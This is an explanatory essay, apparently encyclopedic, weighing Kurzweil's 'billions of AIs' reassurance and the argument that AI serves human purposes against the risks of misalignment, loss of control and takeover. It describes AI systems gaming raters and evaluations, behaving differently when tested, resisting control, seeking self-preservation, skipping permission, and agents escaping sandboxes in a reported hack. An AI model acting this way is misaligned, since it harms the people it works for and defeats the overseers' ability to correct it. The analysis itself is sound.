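# Will AI serve people or enslave them? The argument that billions of harmless AIs already exist

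## What was claimed, and what the words mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or steering a car. People have long told stories in which intelligent machines turn on their makers, and since the mid-2010s scientists and company heads have also argued publicly over whether something like this could happen. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist who was then a director of engineering at Google, gave a short and much-repeated reply to the fear in March 2017, at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas. He called the feared scenario "not realistic" and said that the world had not one or two AIs but "billions", and that they were making people smarter.

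The reports differ on what scenario Kurzweil was dismissing. The fullest account, Sabin's *The Singularity is Coming in 2045 and Will Make Humans 'Sexier'*, describes a science-fiction story in which a few superintelligent AIs attack humanity. In Futurism's *Kurzweil's Predictions*, a single brilliant AI enslaves humanity. BGR's *Ray Kurzweil predicts computers will be as smart as humans* (2017) also describes one AI enslaving humanity, and in the IBTimes UK report the AI is all-powerful and evil. Three of these four reports use the verb "enslave", always in the reporter's words and never in a quotation from Kurzweil. The journalist Catherine Clifford had already used this framing when writing about an earlier talk that Kurzweil gave with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. She summarized his view as that AI would neither destroy people nor enslave them.

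Kurzweil was sure that machines would become powerful. After the festival he emailed his predicted dates to Sabin's magazine, Inverse. He expected an AI to pass a valid Turing test by 2029, meaning that people could not tell its conversation from a human's. For 2045 he predicted the "Singularity", by which he meant that people would multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the intelligence they had created. His calm came from his expectations about who would have AI and how they would use it.

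The press set Kurzweil's remark against warnings from the British physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, from 2014, Hawking said that full AI could end the human race because it would redesign itself ever faster, and people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. Two years later, in a speech opening a research centre in Cambridge, he said that AI might develop "a will of its own" in conflict with ours. The University of Cambridge printed the speech in *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. Musk spoke in Dubai a month before Kurzweil's appearance. CNBC Africa reported that he called an AI smarter than the smartest human a "dangerous situation". He also said that people risked becoming useless because computers can communicate at a trillion bits per second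 and a person typing at about ten. His remedy, which Fortune (2017) also reported, was a fast connection between brain and machine.

That remedy is close to what Kurzweil expected for the 2030s, so the two men agreed more than the headlines suggested. Hawking feared that people would die out or lose a conflict, and Musk feared that they would stop mattering, but none of these warnings is about slavery.

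### The terms

A narrow AI is a system built for one kind of task. A spam filter sorts mail and a route planner finds routes, and neither can do the other's task.

General-purpose AI is a single trained model that can do many kinds of task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that grew out of a 2023 intergovernmental summit, similarly describes such systems as performing a wide variety of tasks rather than specialising in one function. For example, the same chatbot can draft a letter to a landlord and explain a child's homework, without anyone having written a separate program for each.

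An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cheap weekend in Lisbon gets a list of flights. An agent given the same request would search for flights, compare them, fill in the booking forms and pay. Both may use the same model, since "agent" describes how people run a model and what they connect it to.

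These distinctions matter because the leading AI systems are of a different kind than in 2017. Most of the AI that people used then was narrow, or was a phone assistant with a limited set of commands. The most capable systems are now general-purpose models, which companies and private users increasingly run as agents. Using evidence up to the end of 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimate that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI. They also found that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

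Misalignment means that a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. In his 2018 *Scientific American* article, *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them*, University of Washington computer scientist Pedro Domingos advised readers to think twice before telling a self-driving car to get them to the airport on time at all costs. A car that ran every red light on the way would be following the instruction literally but not doing what the passenger wanted, and it could do this without malice or consciousness.

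Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or stop AI systems. Bengio and colleagues add that there is no clear path to regaining control, which excludes an ordinary malfunction that an engineer fixes the next day. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines the term to cover two routes. In one, AI systems actively undermine the measures meant to control them, as a cruise control would on a small scale if it kept accelerating while the driver braked. In the other, people cede control passively, like a shop owner who has let software do all the ordering for ten years and no longer employs anyone who could do it by hand. The owner can switch the software off at any time, but not without seriously disrupting the business.

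The dates of the sources matter when judging how close present systems are to either route. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the day lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. Later that year, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* referred to evidence that AI systems already use limited control-undermining capabilities in certain scenarios. The two statements are compatible because a system can resist control in a test and still be far too weak to escape it permanently.

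AI takeover is narrower than loss of control. It means that AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will, whatever they then do with people. Similarly, a caretaker who changes the locks, keeps the rents and cannot be removed has taken over the building, even if the owners still live there.

Disempowerment, the widest term, means that people as a whole lose influence over their future, with or without force. Something like this has happened to the founder of a family firm who still has the corner office but whom nobody consults any more. Every takeover involves a loss of control and leaves people disempowered, but people can also lose their influence without a machine seizing it.

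Researchers who worry about advanced AI now mostly write in these terms. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews their threat models, or accounts of how the harm could come about. In one, Cotra argues that the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI probably leads to a loss of control unless developers take specific countermeasures. In another, Aguirre places the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The spam filters of 2017 were not general and had little autonomy, while today's agents are quite general and increasingly autonomous.

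### Enslavement, extinction and disempowerment

An enslaved person is alive and forced to work for someone else's ends. The enslavement scenario, the prediction that AI will rule over people and force them to serve its ends, therefore requires an AI that has some use for human labour. Extinction does not require this. *The singularity* (Sulleyman, 2017) sets Kurzweil's optimism beside Hawking's remark that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project might flood an anthill without hating ants, because the ants are in the way of a reasonable goal. Disempowerment can happen without masters or deaths, as in the future Musk described, where people are alive and possibly comfortable but of no use to anyone.

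Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot and was hopeful about AI, told the BBC that nobody could know whether a machine smarter than people would help them, ignore and sideline them, or destroy them. He did not list enslavement as a possibility.

Because the outcomes differ in what brings them about, a reason against one can leave the others untouched. Domingos shows how easily they run together. He names three worries in one sentence, that machines will take people's jobs, enslave them or exterminate them, and answers that this is unlikely because machines have no will of their own. As a reply to the fear of enslavement this has real force, since it is hard to picture a slave-master who wants nothing. Against extermination it is weaker: the dam drowns the ants although it has no will, and the engineer behind it wished them no harm. Against the loss of jobs it does nothing. Domingos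 himself recalls that most Americans were farmers two hundred years ago and that machines have replaced almost all of them, and those machines had no will either. (He has a separate and better answer about jobs, which is that the change did not cause massive unemployment.)

Kurzweil's reply has a similar limit. Having AI in billions of hands makes a single machine tyrant look less likely, but it doesn't address Musk's fear that people could become useless. That could happen with billions of capable AIs as well as with one, and it might even happen sooner, since there would be an AI available for every job.

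### The two arguments, step by step

According to the service argument, AI will not enslave people because they build it to serve human purposes. Domingos gave one of the argument's clearest statements, which is separated into steps below.

1. People build AI systems and set their goals.
2. An AI system has no will of its own: it pursues the goals that people intend for it and nothing else. *(Disputed.)*
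3. People check the results and reject whatever misses the goal or breaks a constraint, such as the rules of the road.
4. Therefore AI will not come to rule people for ends of its own.

The second premise can fail in two ways. Hawking's Cambridge speech contradicts it directly by allowing that an AI might one day develop a will. The other objection is that machines can do things people don't intend even if they want nothing in the human sense. Domingos explains that learning systems differ from ordinary programs in their flexibility in working out how to reach a goal. That flexibility makes them useful, but it also explains the airport car's failure, since the passenger chose only the destination and the car ran red lights to get there. Evidence that an AI has no will of its own is therefore not yet evidence that it does only what people intend.

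The third premise backs up the second, but it is only as reliable as the checking. A passenger can notice a red light, but a long piece of work by an agent is harder to judge. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations.

The conclusion is also narrower than the title of Domingos's article suggests. It rules out an AI that dominates people for its own ends, but does not address people who use AI to dominate others. Domingos himself called human misuse the central worry and warned of what an authoritarian government could do with such systems. Hawking similarly spoke of new ways for the few to oppress the many.

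The many-AIs argument is Kurzweil's. Besides the festival remark it draws on an earlier essay for Time, in which he answered Hawking and Musk directly. In films, he wrote, one or two groups fight for control of "the AI", or the AI fights humanity; in reality AI was already in one or two billion hands, and a child in Africa with a smartphone had better access to knowledge than the President of the United States had enjoyed twenty years before. As premises:

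1. The world already has billions of AIs, in the hands of a great many people.
2. These AIs make their users more capable, and none of them has enslaved anyone.
3. As AI becomes more capable it will stay in many hands and remain as harmless, and no single system will be able to overpower people and all the other systems. *(Disputed.)*
4. Therefore it is unrealistic to expect that one AI will enslave humanity.

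The first two premises describe the present and are easy to grant, apart from the question of what Kurzweil was counting as one AI. The third is a forecast, and most of it went unstated in Austin, though the conclusion does not follow without it. The essay supplies part of it: Kurzweil expected the use of AI to grow as it got smarter. That bears on how widely AI will spread, but not on whether a far more capable system would behave as its simpler predecessors have, or whether the other systems would restrain one that did not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that either one AI system or many could drive a loss of control, so it remains an open question whether the number of AIs is reassuring.

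One of the two arguments can fail without the other failing. The service argument is about the goals of each system, while the many-AIs argument is about the whole population of them. A person who expects the occasional misaligned AI can still believe that the others will contain it. Kurzweil did not rely only on the number of AIs. In *Time*, he compared AI with fire, which warmed houses and burned down villages, and wrote that the most important way to keep it safe was to work on human governance and social institutions.

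## The view that machines have no wish to rule

The best-known versions of the service argument all depend on its second premise, that an AI system has no will of its own, but they support it with different reasons.

Domingos argued in Scientific American that AI is about as likely to turn on people as a hand is to slap its owner. He reasoned that engineers give a learning machine a general goal, such as learning to play checkers, and the machine gets better at it with experience without changing the goal.

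In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker describes intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says that the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. He argues that people combine reasoning with a desire to beat rivals and amass resources because both came from natural selection, which is competitive, and that engineers have no need to build that desire into a machine. Pinker compares the fear that a clever machine will want to rule to a fear that jets, having outflown eagles, will start carrying off cattle. He had made the same point in 2015, when he accused pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Shermer's *Apocalypse A.I.* (2017) quotes that remark with approval.

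In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made an evolutionary argument in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They wrote that intelligence is an adaptation that helps an animal survive, like horns or claws, and does not create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. AI systems never went through natural selection, they argued, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They drew their evidence from other intelligent animals, such as Asian elephants. The females live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Zador and LeCun inferred that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

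The elephants are good evidence that a creature can be intelligent without wanting to dominate, and many people who fear AI accept this. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks, told CBS News in *We're racing towards huge dangers* that intelligence can serve "really, really bad goals", whether people hold those goals or the AI does. He and Pinker draw opposite conclusions from the same premise, that intelligence brings no particular goals with it. If they are right about that, a clever machine won't necessarily be a tyrant, but it won't necessarily be kind or obedient either. The outcome depends on which goals an AI ends up with and how it gets them.

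### How a trained system gets its aims

Domingos's example of a programmed goal was finding the shortest route from the hotel to the airport. The programmer of a route planner defines "shortest" in kilometres or minutes, and the program compares routes by that measure, so anyone who can read the code can find the goal in it.

The code of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, contains no such line. Developers begin with a network of billions of adjustable numbers. They feed it text and have it assign a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which can be part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the numbers so that the actual next word would have received a higher probability. Developers usually measure the error as the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the right word, so a probability of 0.2 means an error of about 1.6, and 0.5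 means an error of about 0.7. After training on trillions of words, the network can continue almost any text, including recipes and ransom notes.

At this point the language model may continue a question with five more questions, because its training text contains lists of questions. So developers train it further, first on examples of good answers. They then ask people to compare pairs of answers, and train a second network to predict which answer people will prefer. They adjust the language model until its answers score well with this second network. In programming and mathematics, the score often comes from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

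People therefore program the training by choosing the text, the scoring rule and the method of adjustment, but they do not write down the aim the finished model acts on. The adjustments produce some tendency, and more than one tendency can fit the same training record. Suppose that raters reward truthful answers. A model that has learned to tell the truth and one that has learned to say whatever raters will believe get identical scores, as long as the raters know the truth. The two models give different answers only on questions where the raters are wrong, and there the second model scores better.

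Domingos's checkers program does not have this problem, because its makers want it only to win and the score measures winning exactly. Nobody has a score like that for being helpful and doing no harm. His statement that the goals stay the same is also less reassuring for a language model. The scoring rule that developers apply during training stays the same, but once people are using the model, it acts on what it has learned, which may not match what the rule was meant to reward.

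None of this makes a wish to rule likely. Developers reward helpful answers and penalise threats, so a model may well have learned to be helpful. But the argument that it will serve people then rests on an inference from its training, whereas a route planner's owner can read the code. The strength of that inference depends on how closely the reward tracks what people want and whether the raters can judge the model's work.

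Training on human writing could also lead to self-preservation, a possibility Zador and LeCun did not discuss. Humans did evolve, and their writing is full of people pleading for their lives, plotting against rivals and refusing to be replaced. A network that predicts such text well has learned the patterns of that behaviour without having evolved. Whether those patterns ever guide its actions is an empirical question that its lack of an evolutionary past cannot settle.

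### Understanding a command and acting on it

Pinker also argues against the fear that an AI might carry out a harmless order in a disastrous way. In the stories he mocks, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, and one told to make people happy puts them all on dopamine drips. Pinker calls these scenarios self-refuting because they depend on two unlikely assumptions. People would have to be clever enough to design an all-powerful AI, yet foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. The AI would have to be brilliant enough to rewire brains, yet make elementary mistakes about what people meant. He says a robot would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting the lamp only in a television comedy, since interpreting a speaker's intention in context is part of intelligence.

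Pinker's view and Domingos's warning about the airport car, from the same year, can both be right despite seeming to contradict each other, because Domingos was describing the systems of the day and Pinker a far more capable one. Programs at the time were poor at context. Pinker mentions one that captioned a picture of an impending plane crash as an airplane parked on the tarmac. Developments since 2018 have favoured Pinker on this point. Present chatbots handle ordinary requests much better, and hardly anyone would expect one to misunderstand "Kill the light".

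Understanding what someone wants is different from being moved to do it. The better a swindler understands his victim's hopes, the more he can take. A tax adviser may know what parliament meant by a rule and still recommend the loophole. Similarly, a very capable AI could know that its developers would object to a plan and still carry it out, if its training had left it with an aim that the plan served.

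Pinker's first argument supports this objection. He warns against confusing "thinking with wanting", and interpreting an instruction is thinking. If intelligence does not make a machine want power, it does not make the machine want what its users want either. Pinker might reply that he defines intelligence to include choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals. That helps only if the machine's goals include those of its users, which is the point in dispute.

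His remaining premise, that people would not hand over control without testing, is about how careful developers are. It may be true, but tests measure what a system does, and a system that understood its testers well could pass either because it shared their aims or because passing served some other aim.

Michael Shermer's column gives a different reply, from the science writer Michael Chorost. Chorost says that as soon as an AI wants anything, it lives in a world of rewards and punishments, including punishments from people for behaving badly. The threat of punishment would give people some control over even a selfish machine, as it usually does over selfish humans. But people would have to notice the bad behaviour and remain strong enough to punish it, so the threat offers least protection against a system that can hide what it does.

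### Whether AI has escaped evolution

Zador and LeCun argue that AI has no survival instinct because it did not evolve. This assumes that only evolution could produce such an instinct. AI might also pick one up by learning from human text. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who debated LeCun on this in 2019, argues that almost any task would also give a machine a reason to stay switched on until it has finished.

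Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, also disputes the starting point. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AI is already evolving. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds leave more successors than others, so it can happen without genes or bodies. According to Hendrycks, AI meets these conditions because companies make many versions, base new ones on old ones and drop the less successful. He argues that companies and armies that fear falling behind will favour AIs that take over human roles, gain influence and deceive when it helps them, so these traits can spread even if nobody wants them.

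A modest advantage would be enough. Imagine that one AI agent in a hundred works faster because it skips asking for permission, and that this kind gains 20 per cent on the rest with every round of purchases. After 25 rounds it makes up about half of all agents, although no buyer ever asked for an agent that ignores people. (The numbers are invented; the arithmetic is the ordinary arithmetic of selection.)

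The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answer Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). They compare the development of AI to the domestication of animals, in which people decide which animals breed. Dogs became friendly over thousands of years because people selected for friendliness, among other traits. Developers and customers can likewise prefer docile and obedient systems, so even ruthless competition between companies need not produce ruthless machines. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that if AIs began to copy themselves without human supervision, selection would work on them as it works in the wild, and that this could be very dangerous.

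Another objection is that a product can succeed without having any drive to survive, as a best-selling screwdriver does. Domingos describes a laboratory at Columbia University where researchers pick the robots that crawl or fly best, mix and mutate their specifications, and build the next generation. After thousands of generations, this process produces robot spiders and dragonflies. There is no sign that selecting robots for their ability to crawl also made them ambitious.

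Hendrycks can grant this about screwdrivers and spiders, because his worry concerns agents that make decisions, and a tendency to gain influence could be what makes such agents sell. The dog comparison also depends on how well the breeder knows the animal. Someone who keeps a dog finds out quickly if it bites, but a company that buys an AI agent sees only the finished work and the bill, and may never learn where the agent cut corners. Competition will tend to favour what buyers can see and reward, so they will probably get obedience if they can see it, but may get results by whatever means if results are all they can see. Hendrycks has shown that people should not assume AI is free from selection, but his stronger claim, that selection will favour selfish AI, depends on how closely people watch it.

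### Building the instincts in

LeCun has since proposed a way of deliberately giving machines safe motives. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) sketches a design with six modules, three of which matter most here. A "world model" predicts what will happen after a series of actions. A "cost module" rates the machine's discomfort in each predicted state as a single number. An "actor" searches for the series of actions with the lowest expected discomfort and carries out the first action, after which the process can repeat. A household robot holding a knife would compare several routes across the kitchen, predict that one brings the blade close to a child, give that route a high cost and take another.

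The cost module consists of a "critic", which learns to predict future discomfort, and an "intrinsic cost", which is hard-wired so that learning cannot alter it. Engineers would write in the basic aims and could read them afterwards, which makes the design much closer to Domingos's route planner than to a language model. It is meant to ensure that the service argument holds for any machine built this way.

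In August 2025 LeCun described the rules he would build into AI. He was responding to a speech by Hinton, who had left Google to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Hinton proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" to counter its tendency to seek more control. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own idea, "objective-driven AI". According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, he considered two guardrails imperative, submission to humans and empathy. He would add many simple rules, such as not running people over, and he called all of these the equivalent of instincts or drives in animals.

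Hinton and LeCun disagree about submission. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that Hinton doesn't expect anyone to keep a more intelligent machine permanently subservient. He wants it to care for people as a mother cares for her child. But both men think somebody has to give the machine good motives. This is more demanding than the position LeCun took with Zador in 2019, when the absence of bad instincts seemed to be enough.

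LeCun's design also brings back some of the instincts whose absence was supposed to be reassuring. Steven Byrnes, a full-time researcher on the motives of brain-like AI, quotes LeCun's paper on this point in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. A robot's intrinsic cost would include measures corresponding to "pain", "hunger" and "instinctive fears", covering conditions such as a low battery or dangerous heat. It is sensible for a robot to avoid these conditions, but doing so amounts to a rudimentary concern for its own survival. Byrnes points out that a machine that dislikes a low battery has a reason to seek control of the charger.

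Byrnes's main objection is to the hard-wired empathy. An engineer can write a rule about battery charge in a line of code because a sensor measures the charge, but no sensor measures human joy. LeCun's paper gives only a few phrases on the subject, so Byrnes guesses at a method. He imagines that people would watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether a human nearby is happy, is praising the robot or is in pain. Engineers would then combine the scores, train a network to predict the result, freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

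The machine would now have a fixed aim, but the aim would be a high score from that network. Byrnes describes a robot that straps people to beds and gives them endless morphine and heroin, so that they deliriously thank it for keeping the drip running and every question gets a perfect score. He uses this example, which he does not present as an exact prediction, to show that the network has to judge situations unlike any the human scorers saw, and that the critic then has to extrapolate again when it estimates the cost of plans nobody has tried. The actor searches those plans for the lowest cost, so if either network mistakenly rates a bad plan as good, the search is likely to find that plan.

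Freezing the network prevents it from drifting, as LeCun intends, but it also preserves any mistake already in it. Hard-wired empathy would still be learned, so it would share the weakness of a language model's aims. The objection is much weaker against the simple rules. A robot can measure, at least roughly, the distance between its arm and the nearest person, and a rule like "don't swing a knife near people" doesn't require a theory of human happiness.

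Byrnes considers the problem unsolved but not hopeless. One reply to him, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes changes to the architecture that might meet his objections. Meta AI conceded in its account of the design that many parts were still undefined, including how to train the critic.

### LeCun's case in 2026

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to develop this kind of AI at his own company, AMI Labs. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports that the company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, on the premise that language models are the wrong starting point. He therefore gains if people believe language models are limited. But he was calm about AI before the company existed, and the heads of the companies he criticises also have money at stake.

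LeCun's public case now relies less on motive than it did in 2019. At Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, he said language models were too limited to be a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"*, 2026). In Seoul the following month, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said current AI was not smart enough to control humanity. The Korean report *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"* (Park, 2026) adds that he thought developers could fine-tune language models to withhold dangerous answers, and that AI would improve too gradually for an all-powerful system to appear suddenly. He had made a similar point to TIME in *Yann LeCun*, comparing AI with airliners, which engineers made safe over decades of careful work.

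These claims are about ability and pace, and they could be true of a machine with any motives. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) quotes his November 2026 accusation that a rival, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, exaggerates the dangers of AI to get freely downloadable models banned and keep control for himself. Even if that is true, it is not evidence of how an AI system will behave.

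LeCun came closest to the old argument when he discussed that summer's incidents, including the July hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he had "zero concerns" about the incidents. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed their sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments meant to contain them, which he called leaky and "horribly designed". He considered such incidents entirely preventable.

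LeCun may be right that the agents had no purpose beyond their assignment. But OpenAI had put them in sandboxes to keep them from reaching other companies' computers, and they reached them anyway. By LeCun's own account, agents with no wish to rule anybody did serious harm while doing their work, and people had badly built the barrier that should have stopped them.

The claim that AI is not smart enough will also eventually stop being true, and LeCun is among those trying to make AI smarter. He told an audience in Paris in June 2026 that AMI Labs hoped to build systems that could plan, reason and perhaps reach human intelligence, though not within a year. He would need the guardrails to work on those systems, including empathy, which nobody yet knows how to build into a machine.

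## The view that AI in billions of hands cannot become a master

Kurzweil's reassurance depends more on who has AI than on what its goals are. He expects AI to reach nearly everybody and make each person more capable, so that people would never be helpless against a machine. His remark in Austin gave only part of this view, which he has defended since at least 2014.

### Kurzweil's case

The case begins with the falling price of computing. In a 2017 talk, published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, Kurzweil said that the price of a given amount of computing halves every year. At that rate, computing that costs $1,000 today will cost about $1 in ten years. He concluded that only the wealthy can afford a new information technology while it works badly, and that it is almost free by the time it works well. He gave the example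 of smartphones, of which he counted 3 billion and expected 6 billion within a couple of years.

He also sees AI as an extension of the person using it. People made tools to reach fruit they could not reach, and machines to put up buildings they could not put up by hand. He likewise called phones "brain extenders." If he is right, a more capable AI makes its user more capable. He told the audience that AI was not an invasion of intelligent machines from Mars. Nine years later, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quoted him as saying of machines that use language, "It did not come from Mars. We created that."

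Kurzweil expects people to eventually merge with AI. His 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, describes layers of virtual neurons that would run on remote computers and give people millions of times the computing power of their own brains. In an October 2025 lecture, covered by MIT News in *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, he said that molecule-sized robots would enter the brain through its capillaries in the 2030s and connect it to those computers. AI could hardly enslave people who had merged with it, since it would no longer be separate from them.

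In *Time* he wrote that groups of people would go on fighting, each with AI on its side, but he took comfort from figures in Pinker's 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. By those figures, the rate of death in war has fallen by a factor of hundreds in six centuries, and the murder rate by a factor of tens.

Kurzweil's model for safety rules is a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California. Scientists there assessed the dangers of recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced together from different sources, and drew up guidelines. Kurzweil wrote in 2014 that there had been no significant problems in the 39 years since. In 2017 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that abuse of biotechnology had so far harmed nobody, though he added that the rules needed constant revision. For AI, he mentioned the idea of defining each program's mission clearly and building in encrypted safeguards against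 unauthorised use.

The fall in violence is evidence about how people treat one another. It suggests that people with powerful AI are somewhat more likely to use it peacefully, but it has little bearing on a system that acts against its owner's wishes. Catastrophes can also still happen while average violence falls. Kurzweil pointed out that the Second World War killed 50 million people and that the technology of the time made it worse. He said he was optimistic that humanity would make it through, but less optimistic about avoiding "difficult episodes" on the way.

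### The dangers he concedes

Kurzweil has never denied that AI could be catastrophic, although the press presented him as unworried. Six months after Austin, he told Lev-Ram (2017), in *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn’t Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job*, that AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology were potential existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival. He thought history showed that technology had helped people more than it hurt them.

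His concessions have since become more specific. In *The Promise and Peril of AI* (2024), adapted from his book, Kurzweil writes that an AI general enough to stop a nuclear attack could also be used for offence. He expects military powers to have strong incentives to race for superintelligence, and thinks they may neglect safety as they race. He also accepts that people will be unable to fully understand most of a superintelligent AI's decisions, even if it explains them. He compares this to a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human and describes its strategy to the world champion, who still cannot entirely grasp it. This weakens the service argument's premise that people check the results and reject the bad ones.

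Kurzweil's account of how widely AI is spread also changed. In 2014 he said AI was already in a billion or two hands. In 2024 he wrote that people should "work toward" a world in which its powers are broadly distributed. The two statements are consistent if he meant phones in 2014 and superintelligence in 2024, but then the wide use of smartphones does not show who will have superintelligence.

Kurzweil's timetable leaves a gap too. He expects AI to match human intelligence by 2029, brains to connect to the cloud around 2035, and the full merger to follow ten years later. For at least six years, and perhaps sixteen, machines as intelligent as people would exist alongside people who can reach them only through a screen. He considers it arbitrary whether a brain extender sits inside the skull or in a pocket. That may be true for looking up a fact, but keeping a phone nearby does not make a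 person much better at judging an AI's plan.

Kurzweil is now helping to build the connection as an adviser to Subsense, a Californian start-up he joined in September 2026, as Oreskovic reported in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026). The company wants people to inhale nanoparticles that a magnetic headset would control inside the brain. International Business Times Australia reported in *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface* that Subsense showed a non-working mock-up of the headset, and that Neuralink, Musk's company, has put chips into the brains of roughly a dozen people, which lets paralysed patients control a computer by thought. So the merger, if it has begun at all, has begun with very few patients.

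Even a complete merger would not settle where human decisions are made. Kurzweil raises this problem himself, because he expects human thinking to be largely nonbiological by the late 2030s. He suggests that people stop relying on the distinction between humans and AI and concentrate on making the systems safe. That is sensible advice, but it means safety has to come from something other than the merger. A person who did most of their thinking on remote computers would also depend on whoever ran those computers.

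In the 2025 lecture, Kurzweil said that the threats of AI "are real" and that people must take them seriously, which he thought they were doing. He concluded that humanity was not doomed to fail at controlling them.

### What "billions of AIs" counts

Kurzweil did not say in Austin what he was counting. In *Time* he had counted hands, and at the Council on Foreign Relations he counted phones. TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil’s 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today* recalls an interview in which he defined AI broadly, as making machines that perform functions people associate with human intelligence. He complained that the public stopped calling anything AI once it worked. By his definition, a phone that recognises its owner's face, transcribes speech and filters spam contains three AIs, and the world has many billions of AIs, nearly all of them narrow.

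The number is much smaller for general-purpose AI, and it keeps falling as the unit changes.

In a talk, Kurzweil put the number of smartphones in 2017 at 3 billion. But phones mostly give people access to AI that runs elsewhere. He said in the same talk that a phone multiplies its power a millionfold by connecting to computers in the cloud.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI. This is the figure closest to what Kurzweil meant by "hands", and it supports him because few technologies have reached so many people so quickly.

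To answer questions, a company loads a model's billions of numbers into the memory of a group of chips. This is one running copy, and it can work on many people's requests at once. If 20 million people are using a chatbot at some moment and each copy serves 100 of them, the company needs 200,000 copies. Companies seldom publish the real number, which also depends on how many agents are working in the background, but sharing copies keeps it well below the number of users.

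**Distinct trained models.** All copies of one version of a model contain the same numbers, learned in training. A student in Nairobi and a lawyer in Oslo who use the same version of a chatbot share one trained model, and only their conversations differ. A developer typically offers a few versions at a time. Anyone can also download a great many models from sites such as Hugging Face, but a large share are adapted from a much smaller number of base models.

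Training a frontier model is so expensive that only a handful of companies do it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A few Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek, are not far behind.

The number of users is the right figure for judging Kurzweil's claim that AI makes ordinary people more capable. For the fear of a single machine master, the number of separately trained systems matters more, because a hidden flaw in a model's aims would be present in every copy of it. The number of developers also matters, because each of these organisations could change the behaviour of AI for hundreds of millions of people with one update.

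The best answer to this on Kurzweil's side is that some models can be downloaded. Someone who has a model on their own computer can keep using it whatever its developer decides later. In 2017 he praised open-source software for a similar reason and gave the example of TensorFlow, which Google had released to everyone. But TensorFlow is a set of tools for building and training neural networks, and having it does not give anyone a leading model.

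The low number of developers helps one part of Kurzweil's case and hurts another. Rules like those from Asilomar, his favourite precedent, are easiest to keep when few laboratories do the dangerous work, because the heads of those laboratories can meet at one conference and a billion users cannot. The more a few companies control advanced AI, the better that precedent fits, but the weaker his claim that AI is in everyone's hands becomes. Neither concentrated nor widespread control would show that many separate AIs would restrain one another.

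### Drexler's collection of services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed a version of the argument that does not depend on the number of phones or owners. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) observed that studies of superintelligence typically picture it as a mind, a rational agent that pursues its goals. Researchers first devised this abstraction as an idealised model of human decision makers. Drexler proposed instead to look at how people produce AI systems and what those systems do.

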